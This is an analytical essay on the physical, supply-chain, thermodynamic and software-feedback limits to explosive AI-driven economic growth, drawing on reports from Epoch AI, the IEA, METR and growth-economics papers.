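Even the Sun's whole output would last an economy that doubled every year only until year 44. After that, it would have to reach other stars, and the speed of light would limit how fast it could grow. The number of stars within reach rises with the volume of a sphere, so for energy use to grow at a rate r, the sphere's radius must grow at a third of r. The edge of the sphere can't move faster than light, which means that exponential growth has to end once the radius reaches

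3 × speed of light / r

If an economy spreads out at the speed of light, the volume within its reach grows too slowly to double every year once it has spread 4.3 light-years, barely farther than the nearest star. Expansion could continue beyond that distance, but at a falling percentage rate. After a century, the volume would be growing by only 3 percent a year.

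## Limits on chips, electricity and computation

AI companies already want more computing power than they can buy, although the planet still has room for several doublings of energy use. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, electricity was the most common obstacle to new AI capacity in 2024 and 2025, and chips became the main one in 2026. Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip released several years ago, costs more now than it did at release, even though newer chips do far more work.

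The supply of AI chips is still growing very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Because chips are improving, a dollar spent on them buys about 49 percent more computing each year, so spending must be growing by about 68 percent a year to account for the rest. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and the sales figures don't yet include Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

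The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the increase at 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the raw computing power of all chips in use rose 2.6-fold. The difference comes largely from newer chips, which are better suited to running agents. Counting chips, or even operations per second, can therefore understate how much work AI capital does.

### From the chip factory to the power line

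Making an AI chip takes months. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. It etches the processor onto a silicon wafer about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, according to Epoch AI. About eight weeks after etching, TSMC joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. The finished chip then needs a server, a building, and electricity.

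Expanding any of these steps takes years. The table combines waiting times from CNAS, Epoch AI and the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026).

| What has to be added | Typical wait | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or memory factory | 2 to 4 years | Clean rooms, where one speck of dust can ruin a chip |
| Gigawatt data centre | About 2 years | Construction and installation |
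| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | More orders than factories can fill |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | More orders than factories can fill |
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places | Safety studies, new power lines and crowded queues |

The scarcest part of the chip has changed several times. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. That shortage eased as TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025. Memory then became scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory's share of an AI chip's component costs rose from half to two-thirds in two years, and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Advanced processors are likely to run short next.

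By outbidding other buyers, AI companies could increase their supply of processors much more than their supply of memory. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor wafers, and makers of phones and computers used most of the rest. If all of these wafers went to AI chips, production of those chips could grow about eightfold, or three doublings, without a new factory. AI already accounts for most of the demand for ordinary memory, so outbidding other buyers would less than double the amount available for AI. Each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory also uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

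AI's demand for memory chips is already raising prices for other buyers. According to the IEA, memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and analysts expected the smartphone market to shrink by 13 percent in 2026. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think price rises linked to AI have been large enough to raise headline inflation in the United States.

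Chip makers could have built more factories sooner, but they were afraid of losing money. During the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips from several suppliers to be sure of getting some, and the manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders were left with idle plants. Earlier booms and busts reduced the number of large memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI took off. TSMC's chief executive said of that demand, "I'm also very nervous about it". This is another case of Domar's problem, in which capacity falls short because investors don't expect sales to keep growing. Expectations in one part of the supply chain also affect the others. A company that expects to run short of electricity orders fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to expand.

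Electrical equipment is scarce for similar reasons. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and much of the five-year wait for a turbine is time spent waiting for production to start. Some developers try to avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas, but most of these projects need the same scarce turbines. They also need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because its demand swings sharply and it still needs power while generators are being repaired.

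### Which of these are ceilings

Most of these shortages only delay growth, because more clean rooms, transformers and turbines can be built. When chip packaging was recently in short supply, capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years once TSMC decided to build it.

While a shortage lasts, however, it limits how much AI capacity firms can add in a year. The IEA cites an estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Suppose 30 gigawatts were already running and firms added 25 every year. Capacity would grow by 83 percent in the first year, 45 percent in the second, 31 percent in the third and 24 percent in the fourth. Adding a fixed amount each year gives linear growth, so capacity can keep growing exponentially only if factory output does too.

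Binder's formula for delays gives a rough estimate of how the waits in the table would slow a fully automated economy. Suppose the economy's capital could reproduce itself at a rate of 1 per year if new equipment started work at once. If all new capital took two years to come into use, as a chip factory does, the economy would grow by 53 percent a year. Growth would be 30 percent with the five-year wait for a turbine and 19 percent with the ten-year wait for a grid connection. Most equipment needs neither a turbine nor a new grid connection, so these figures overstate the slowdown. An automated economy could also shorten the wait for turbines by expanding the factories that make them. But the ten-year wait would bring growth below the explosive threshold, and it depends more on planning rules than on factories.

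Chip factories cool their equipment with helium, which comes out of the ground, and nothing else currently does this as well. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026. Chip makers have since relied on stocks and other suppliers. Over many doublings, they would have to recycle helium or change their methods, as with copper.

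### Announced and delivered

Developers have announced far more data centres than they have built. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists more than 350 projects of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. In Texas, large customers waiting for a grid connection, most of them data centres, had asked for about 63 gigawatts by December 2024 and more than 230 by January 2026. The highest demand the state's grid has ever met is 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built. Of the American projects that plan to generate their own power from gas, only about a fifth have started clearing land or building.

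Sites already under construction have a better record. Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2, the data centre Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, would reach the computing power of 1.4 million H100 chips in 2026. The current estimate is 1.5 million, more than any other known site.

New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, now ranks first by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts in November, with Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Only New Carlisle reaches a gigawatt on computing equipment alone, but Colossus 2 and Abilene also reach at least a gigawatt once cooling is included. Quartz (2026) reported in the spring that five sites of at least a gigawatt were due to open during the year. The largest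 site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

The IEA therefore discounts the announcements heavily. In its central projection, data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's total, up from 485 in 2025. AI-focused data centres, whose consumption rose 50 percent in 2025, would use about 465 of the 950, more than three times as much as now. The agency bases this projection on expected server shipments and has hardly changed the total since 2025, despite the surge in investment. It thinks that shortages make faster growth less likely before 2030, but that demand could exceed its projection afterwards, once new factories open.

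This projection implies a marked slowdown. The energy efficiency of the leading AI chips has improved by 30 to 40 percent a year. If that continues while AI data centres triple their use of electricity, their computing power will grow about 13-fold by 2030, or almost 70 percent a year. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, it would grow more than a hundredfold. The shortages therefore look much more likely to slow growth than to stop it.

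### Local opposition to data centres

Some communities try to keep data centres out, mostly because they worry about electricity prices and the local environment. The IEA cites a count of 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. It thinks developers could also lose tax exemptions and other government support as opposition grows.

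These refusals are political limits. When transformers are scarce, high prices encourage factories to make more, but they don't make residents more willing to live beside a data centre. A government can keep a ban for as long as it wants, or lift it. Singapore, for example, paused new data centres in 2019 and has since invited applications for another 200 megawatts.

If one place refuses data centres, another may accept them, as Binder argued about robots. At least 37 US states offered data centres tax incentives in late 2025, and governments in Europe, India and South-East Asia are also trying to attract them. Local opposition could still slow growth considerably, because developers who lose the best sites, those with spare power and a nearby grid, may have to wait longer elsewhere.

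### The least energy a computation needs

If none of these obstacles stopped the expansion, electricity would soon become a much harder limit. AI data centres now use about 150 terawatt-hours a year. If their computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year and chips became 35 percent more efficient each year, in about 11 years the data centres would use as much energy as the whole world does today. Computing power can keep growing that fast for long only if each operation takes far less energy.

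Computing has much more room for this than electric motors do, because today's chips are nowhere near their physical limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit, the smallest unit of information, releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree). At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The reason is that a bit which could have been 0 or 1 is now certainly 0. The memory has become more orderly, and by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become at least as much less orderly, which they do by warming up.

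Ordinary chips erase information constantly. A circuit that computes "A and B" takes in two bits and puts out one. If the answer is 0, the inputs could have been any of three combinations, and nothing in the circuit records which.

Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second and draws about 1,000 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 77 million times the energy needed to erase one bit. How many more times energy efficiency can double depends on how many bits an operation has to erase and how reliable the circuit has to be.

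| Assumption | Least energy per operation (joules) | Doublings of efficiency left | Years at 35 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operation erases one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 26 | 60 |
| Each operation erases 100 bits | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 20 | 45 |
| Each operation erases 1,000 bits | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 16 | 37 |
| As above, with signals strong enough to avoid random errors | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10 | 23 |

The first row is too generous for a conventional chip. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes hundreds of logic gates, most of which discard information, so 100 to 1,000 bits is more realistic. The last row allows for the random jostling of atoms, which would often flip a signal that had only the minimum energy. At about 70 times the minimum, the chance of a flip falls to about one in 10²¹. The table leaves out the energy used to move data along wires, so even ten doublings may be optimistic for chips built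 the way they are today.

Progress may also slow well before it reaches any of these limits. The IEA notes that efficiency gains are already getting smaller as transistors become harder to shrink. Some past gains came from using shorter numbers, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI chips have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little or no room to go further, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

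Still, ten doublings of energy efficiency would let the same power stations run about a thousand times as many AI workers. On the common assumption that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a B200 chip uses about 220 watts for each brain's worth of computing, about 11 times as much as a brain does. After ten doublings, a chip would use about a fifth of a watt for the same computing.

Cooling the chips doesn't get around the limit, at least on Earth. At a hundredth of room temperature, erasing a bit takes a hundredth of the energy, but the refrigerator that carries the heat away uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

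Reversible computing gets around Landauer's limit. The limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erases anything has no minimum energy per operation. The outputs of its circuits contain enough information to reconstruct their inputs. To avoid filling up with intermediate results, the computer can calculate an answer, copy it, and then run the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state. Most of the energy stays in the circuit for the next calculation. The computer eventually has to erase only the answers.

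A reversible circuit has to run slowly to save energy, because the energy it loses in each step is roughly proportional to its speed. Four times as many circuits running at half speed would do twice as much computing with the same power. Reversible computing therefore eases a shortage of energy by using more hardware, which a self-copying economy can produce. Today's AI chips don't work this way, and nobody knows whether reversible computers would be worth building on a large scale.

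In *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, Herrmann-Pillath argues that thermodynamics rules out explosive growth. He accepts that reversible computing could in principle use almost no energy, but says that real computers run fast and far from equilibrium, so they can't get their energy use down even to Landauer's limit. He suspects that large language models are especially wasteful because they collect and store so much data, and he expects efficiency gains to lead to more use. He also doubts that AI could find the most efficient design, since the problem is probably impossible to compute.

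His point about real computers is correct, which is why the last row of the table has 10 doublings instead of 26. But he gives no figure for the limit, and a limit a thousand times above today's efficiency wouldn't prevent an explosion from starting. Engineers have also improved chips for decades by finding better designs, without needing to find the best possible one.

### Output that follows computing power

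More computing power doesn't automatically mean more output, because even unlimited software is worth little if people still have to do physical work such as laying pipes. *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, models an economy in which computers can do every task given enough computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) restates this model and changes one assumption.

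In the model, people or computers can do any task, and

work done on a task = human labour + computing power used / α

where α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the economy does ever more of the task, or the task becomes ever more valuable. As computing power grows, computers take over every bottleneck. People may keep some other work, but growth no longer depends on it.

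Output then grows in step with computing power. By assumption, doubling the amount of every task doubles output, and once computers do nearly all the work that matters, doubling computing power doubles the amount of every task. This is the A·K economy described earlier, with computing power in place of capital. A worker's wage settles at the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Wages needn't fall to zero, but their share of total income does, because the rest of the economy keeps growing.

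Whatever limits computing power therefore also limits output. But the model takes the growth of computing power as given, so it can't explain where the chips and power stations come from.

Bara's change is to give physical tasks a much larger α than mental ones, and some tasks an infinite α. He does this because of Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, often take more computing than tasks they find hard, such as algebra. He cites estimates of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second for reasoning and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for controlling a robot's movements.

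If computing power can grow without limit, computers eventually take over every task except those with an infinite α. Suppose people keep one essential kind of physical work that accounts for half of all costs. In Bara's version, workers then permanently receive half of all income, and output grows half as fast as computing power if the workforce and its productivity stay the same. Output still has no ceiling, but this depends on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between mental and physical work is exactly one. If it were 0.5, then by Jones and Tonetti's formula unlimited computing power could at most double output.

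However, an infinite α is hard to defend on physical grounds. Bara suggests limits such as energy or reaction time, but human brains already do this work on about 20 watts. A more plausible reason for an infinite α is that customers insist on a person, such as a live pitcher or a trusted nurse, which has nothing to do with computing.

The other case, in which computing power has a maximum, is closer to the limits discussed here. People then keep doing an essential physical task if replacing all of them would take more computing power than that maximum. In Bara's example, computing power grows by 22 percent a year, and computers take over mental work after about 11 years and physical work after 92.

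Those dates aren't reliable. The example treats an estimate of the world's AI computing power, 10²² operations a second, as if it were a yearly total, which makes computing power seem about 30 million times scarcer than it is. The example also covers only half a million workers, and computing power is growing much faster than 22 percent a year.

Controlling a robot for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers at the same time would take between 350 and 350,000 times the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to a rough recalculation based on Bara's range for physical work. If AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the low end in about 6 years and the high end in about 14.

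The limit that waste heat sets on computing power is too high to keep people in physical work by itself. If the world released energy until waste heat reached 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, and all of that energy powered chips as efficient as the B200, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations a second. This is more than half a million times the 2025 figure and slightly more than the upper end of the range for robots.

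At the upper end, though, each robot would need about 220 kilowatts of chips to do a job that a person can do on the energy from three meals a day. Few employers would pay for that. If efficiency improved by 35 percent a year, the requirement would fall to one kilowatt in about 18 years. At the lower end, a robot would need only about 220 watts today. How soon computing power turns into physical output therefore depends heavily on an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

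## Whether better software can keep AI capital growing when hardware cannot

If chips, electricity or permits run short, AI developers can still get more useful work from the chips they have by improving the software, and AI systems can help write the improvements. In the strongest version of this argument, each improvement helps produce the next, so a fixed stock of chips does more and more work without needing extra output to pay for it.

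### More work from the same chips

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a developer keeps the same chips and finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, its effective compute doubles. Better software can also reduce the computation needed to run a trained model, so the same chips can run more copies.

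These gains have been large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to train a model that predicts text as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is close to the recent growth in the supply of AI chips. Estimates for newer models vary more. Those cited in the paper put the yearly gain at threefold for the first stage of training and between 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process.

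### When research feeds on itself

Growth economists usually describe research with an equation that Chad Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is software efficiency, c is a constant and R is research effort, which combines researchers (human or AI) with the chips they use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort makes progress only 41 percent faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25 and effort stays the same, the growth rate of A falls by 16 percent each time efficiency doubles.

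Once AI systems do research, better software also raises research effort. Suppose a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises effort by m percent. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λm−β), so it rises over time if

(λ / β) × m > 1

The left-hand side is the strength of the feedback loop. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues split m into two parts: how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient, and how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. Each part is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. Progress can accelerate without more people or chips only if the product of the elasticities around the loop exceeds one.

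In the simplest case, AI does all the research and needs only chips to run on. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so m is 1. The table sets λ at 0.5 and compares a β of 0.25, which gives a loop strength of 2, with a β of 0.75, which gives 0.67. The last column shows the harder case with a fixed number of researchers. The first doubling takes a year in every column.

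| Rise in software efficiency | Years, loop strength 2 | Years, loop strength 0.67 | Years, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold | 3.6 | 7.3 | 18 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.2 | 25 | 260 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 6.1 | 160 | 48,000 |

Above the threshold, each doubling of software efficiency takes 16 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many would fit into 6.3 years. This is finite-time divergence driven by software instead of machines. Below the threshold, the loop is too weak to run away and each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in 25 years instead of 260 years.

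### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

AI researchers need to test their ideas, and most tests use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of models it released. If the stock of chips is fixed, better software can multiply the AI researchers, but they may not be able to run more experiments in total.

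The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments. Suppose researchers initially account for a third of research costs, roughly salaries' share in one estimate of the cost of training leading models. Suppose also that the return to research is 2, as in the fast column above, and that the number of experiments stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort as AI researchers multiply | Strength of the loop |
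|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never exceeds 1.5 times its starting level | Falls from 0.67 towards 0 |
| 1 | Rises 26 percent each time their number doubles | Stays at 0.67 |
| 2 | Eventually rises in proportion to their number | Rises from 0.67 towards 2 |

If the elasticity is 2, the loop passes the threshold once the number of AI researchers has grown fourfold, but if it is 0.5, the loop never does, however good the researchers' software is. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive.

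It is also unclear how much compute future experiments will need. If researchers can test an idea on a small model, better software reduces the compute each test needs, so the same chips can run more tests. If an idea's benefits show only in the largest models, each test will still need a lot of compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. This suggests that some of the past gains depended on having more chips each year.

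Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme example:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. With T at 100 and A at 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A doubles capability to 10,000, but raising A any further does nothing until someone adds chips. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected their training runs to keep growing. If the number of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university researchers already do.

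Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about software alone. It estimates that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put the return to research above 1. The first AI systems able to automate all AI research could then create far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. But Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers, and the number of chips they used also grew. If efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles, the return to research appears to be 1.6. If research effort also tripled when the chips used for experiments are included, the return is only 1.

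Experiments also take time. Training a model involves a long chain of computations, many of which can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips let researchers run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten the longest chain. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models overlook this problem. In those models, enough researchers can make progress at any speed, but no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

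Trammell therefore assumes a limit on how much research effort can be useful at any one time. Better tools for dividing up and coordinating work raise the limit, and progress depends on how fast those tools improve. In the example with a loop strength of 2, suppose efficiency had to double twice before twice as many AI researchers could usefully work together. The loop strength would drop to 1, and efficiency would grow at a steady rate instead of accelerating. If the tools improved somewhat faster than that, growth would still diverge, but later.

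Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion. AI researchers can share code and results without years of training, and they can become more intelligent as well as more numerous. But copies of the same model currently tend to think alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the limit on parallel work rises.

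### Help from more chips and more output

Outside these thought experiments, AI developers buy more chips every year, partly with money that their AI earns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive. For example, better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

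In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth diverges within six years. This result holds even when there are tasks AI can't yet do, as long as automation advances fast enough.

Cunningham and colleagues use this theory to derive a condition for an economy in which output pays for chips and data. The strengths of three channels have to add up to more than one:

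software loop + output that buys training chips and data + output that buys computing for research > 1

Strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would be enough, although none of the channels could sustain acceleration alone.

A ceiling on output would remove most of this support. The second and third channels both depend on how much output rises when AI becomes more capable. At the ceiling, output doesn't rise, so they contribute nothing and only the software loop of 0.6 remains. An AI company could still get more chips by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but only until AI used nearly all the chips.

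Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress. It gives the lowest chance, about 50 percent, to software alone, the loop that needs no new hardware. The chance is 65 percent for improvements in chip technology alone and 80 percent for making more chips. These estimates are judgements, and they aren't independent of the model by Davidson and colleagues, since they draw on mathematical work by two of the same researchers.

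### How strong the software loop is now

To compare their condition with the available data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Each doubling of effective training compute has added about 4.5 points. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which gives a return to research of 1. Growth would then accelerate without more people or chips only if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 percent.

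Their best estimate is about 9 percent. It comes from comparing early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI, with spring 2026, when Anthropic engineers said AI made them four times as productive. The best models gained about 16 points over that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it is based on the engineers' own impressions. In a separate survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers put the gain at 1.4-fold to twofold.

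The estimate of software progress matters as much as the survey. The next table applies the formula to both sets of figures, with research effort still tripling each year. Progress accelerates without more people or chips only if the strength is above 1.

| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Loop strength if software efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if it rises tenfold each year |
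|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold. It uses the survey answer that Cunningham and colleagues distrust and the highest estimate of software progress they cite. Research depends on experiments as well as engineers' work, so making engineers four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold.

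But an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the latest four points alone, the loop strength over that stretch would be about 1.1, even if software efficiency only tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues see clear signs that the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a comparison of research decisions, an Anthropic model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

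AI systems still seem to run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model used in a public speed contest. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of computing. METR estimated from interviews with human contributors that people kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and contest entrants face a much narrower problem than a company that trains frontier models.

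Progress may also come in spurts, because AI is better at some parts of the work. Suppose a training method has two necessary steps that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no computation at all, the whole method would be only twice as efficient. An economy in which people still have to do some essential tasks faces a similar limit, but here the step that AI cannot improve is part of the research itself. Data could be such a step. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most past progress in software came from better data, and some of those improvements, such as filtering out poor text, may work only once.

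Forecasters disagree about how likely AI progress is to speed up. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the forecasters' was 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would automate AI research, but progress would still slow afterwards if the loop strength were below one.

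### Can a fixed power supply prevent divergence?

Jafari and colleagues look for conditions under which physical limits would rule out runaway growth in capability. They start from a bound on how fast capability can improve:

dI/dt ≤ F(I) × S

Here, I is the capability of an AI system, and S is the rate at which its hardware can process information. F(I) describes how much more a system gains from each unit of processing as it becomes more capable. S can't exceed what the power supply allows under Landauer's limit, or what the memory and data connections can carry. A site with fixed equipment and a fixed power supply therefore has a maximum S.

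A maximum S is not enough to prevent divergence. If F(I) were I^1.5, capability could become infinite in finite time even on a constant power supply, because a more capable system would get more improvement out of every operation. If F(I) is I, growth is at most exponential. The proof rules out divergence by assuming that F rises roughly in proportion to capability or more slowly. It therefore assumes an answer to the question Cunningham and colleagues try to settle with data, whether returns to better software are strong enough for software improvement to sustain itself.

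Whether capability can diverge also depends on the scale used to measure it. Jafari and colleagues recommend a scale based on how far a model's errors have fallen towards an unavoidable minimum. Errors can't fall below that minimum, so capability on this scale has a maximum, however much power is available. Only some other quantity, such as the amount of work the system does, could diverge.

In the framework, demand affects the price of output, and therefore the profits that pay for more machines, but the proof doesn't include a limit on how much people want to buy. Jafari and colleagues also find that capital can grow at most exponentially if borrowing is limited and extra machines bring diminishing returns at a given level of AI capability. If AI became more capable as machines accumulated, profits could rise faster than the number of machines, and the argument would no longer hold.

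### Faster progress at predicting text

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published pretraining loss, a measure of progress that doesn't rely on workers' impressions. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures and argued that developers should use this measure to set shared safety standards.

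Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

A strengthening software loop could produce such a break, but so could other causes. Loss also falls when a developer trains with more chips, so it doesn't measure software progress alone. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. On this account, spare computing power also let the company scale up quickly. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. If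 it is right, the fast fall in loss is catch-up and should soon slow.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but its note on this hypothesis received less review than its usual reports.

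Capability can also rise while loss stays the same. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch capability index and o3 scored 149. A 22-point gain would normally take about 30 times as much effective compute. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Reinforcement learning uses chips too, so only part of the gain came from better software.

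In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published a similar curve for the company's models. He calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic expects developers facing a limit on pretraining to put more effort into reinforcement learning or use the time to look for better ways to train. A chip shortage would give them similar reasons to improve their methods, but they would have fewer chips to test new ones.

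### Where software gains must stop

Software efficiency has a ceiling for any fixed task, because the task takes some minimum number of operations. A program that sorts a million names by comparing them in pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons, however it is written. Some programs are already close to their ceiling. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Nobody knows the minimum for tasks such as designing a power plant or running a company.

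A fixed stock of chips can perform only so many operations a second, which limits how many tasks it can complete in that time. Better software can bring the chips closer to this limit but not past it. The equation for research progress omits the limit, which is why it can give an infinite result. Near the limit, further research would no longer raise efficiency, and the loop strength would fall below one whatever it had been before.

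As with energy, the height of the ceiling has less effect on when it is reached if growth accelerates. If software efficiency tripled every year, it would reach 1,000 times today's level in 6.3 years and a million times today's level in 12.6. In the earlier example with a loop strength of 2, where growth accelerates, it would reach the second ceiling less than a year after the first.

### More ability without more output

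Suppose economic output has reached a ceiling, and AI software then becomes a thousand times more efficient. A trillion dollars' worth of chips, which match 67 million brains by the earlier estimate, could then do the mental work of 67 billion brains. Whether AI capital has grown depends on how one measures it.

AI capital has grown a thousandfold when measured by the work it could do, but it has hardly grown at all when measured in units of output, because the second measure values software at its development cost. The earlier ceiling on capital applies only to capital measured in units of output.

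The value of AI capital could even fall while its ability grew. If output can't rise, better software could let firms do the same mental work with a thousandth as many chips. Unless someone had another use for the rest, chips would become cheap and makers would produce fewer of them.

Something like this could happen even without a ceiling on output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad abilities that raise output across the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow ones. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because AI can easily check its own work in software, games and mathematics. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

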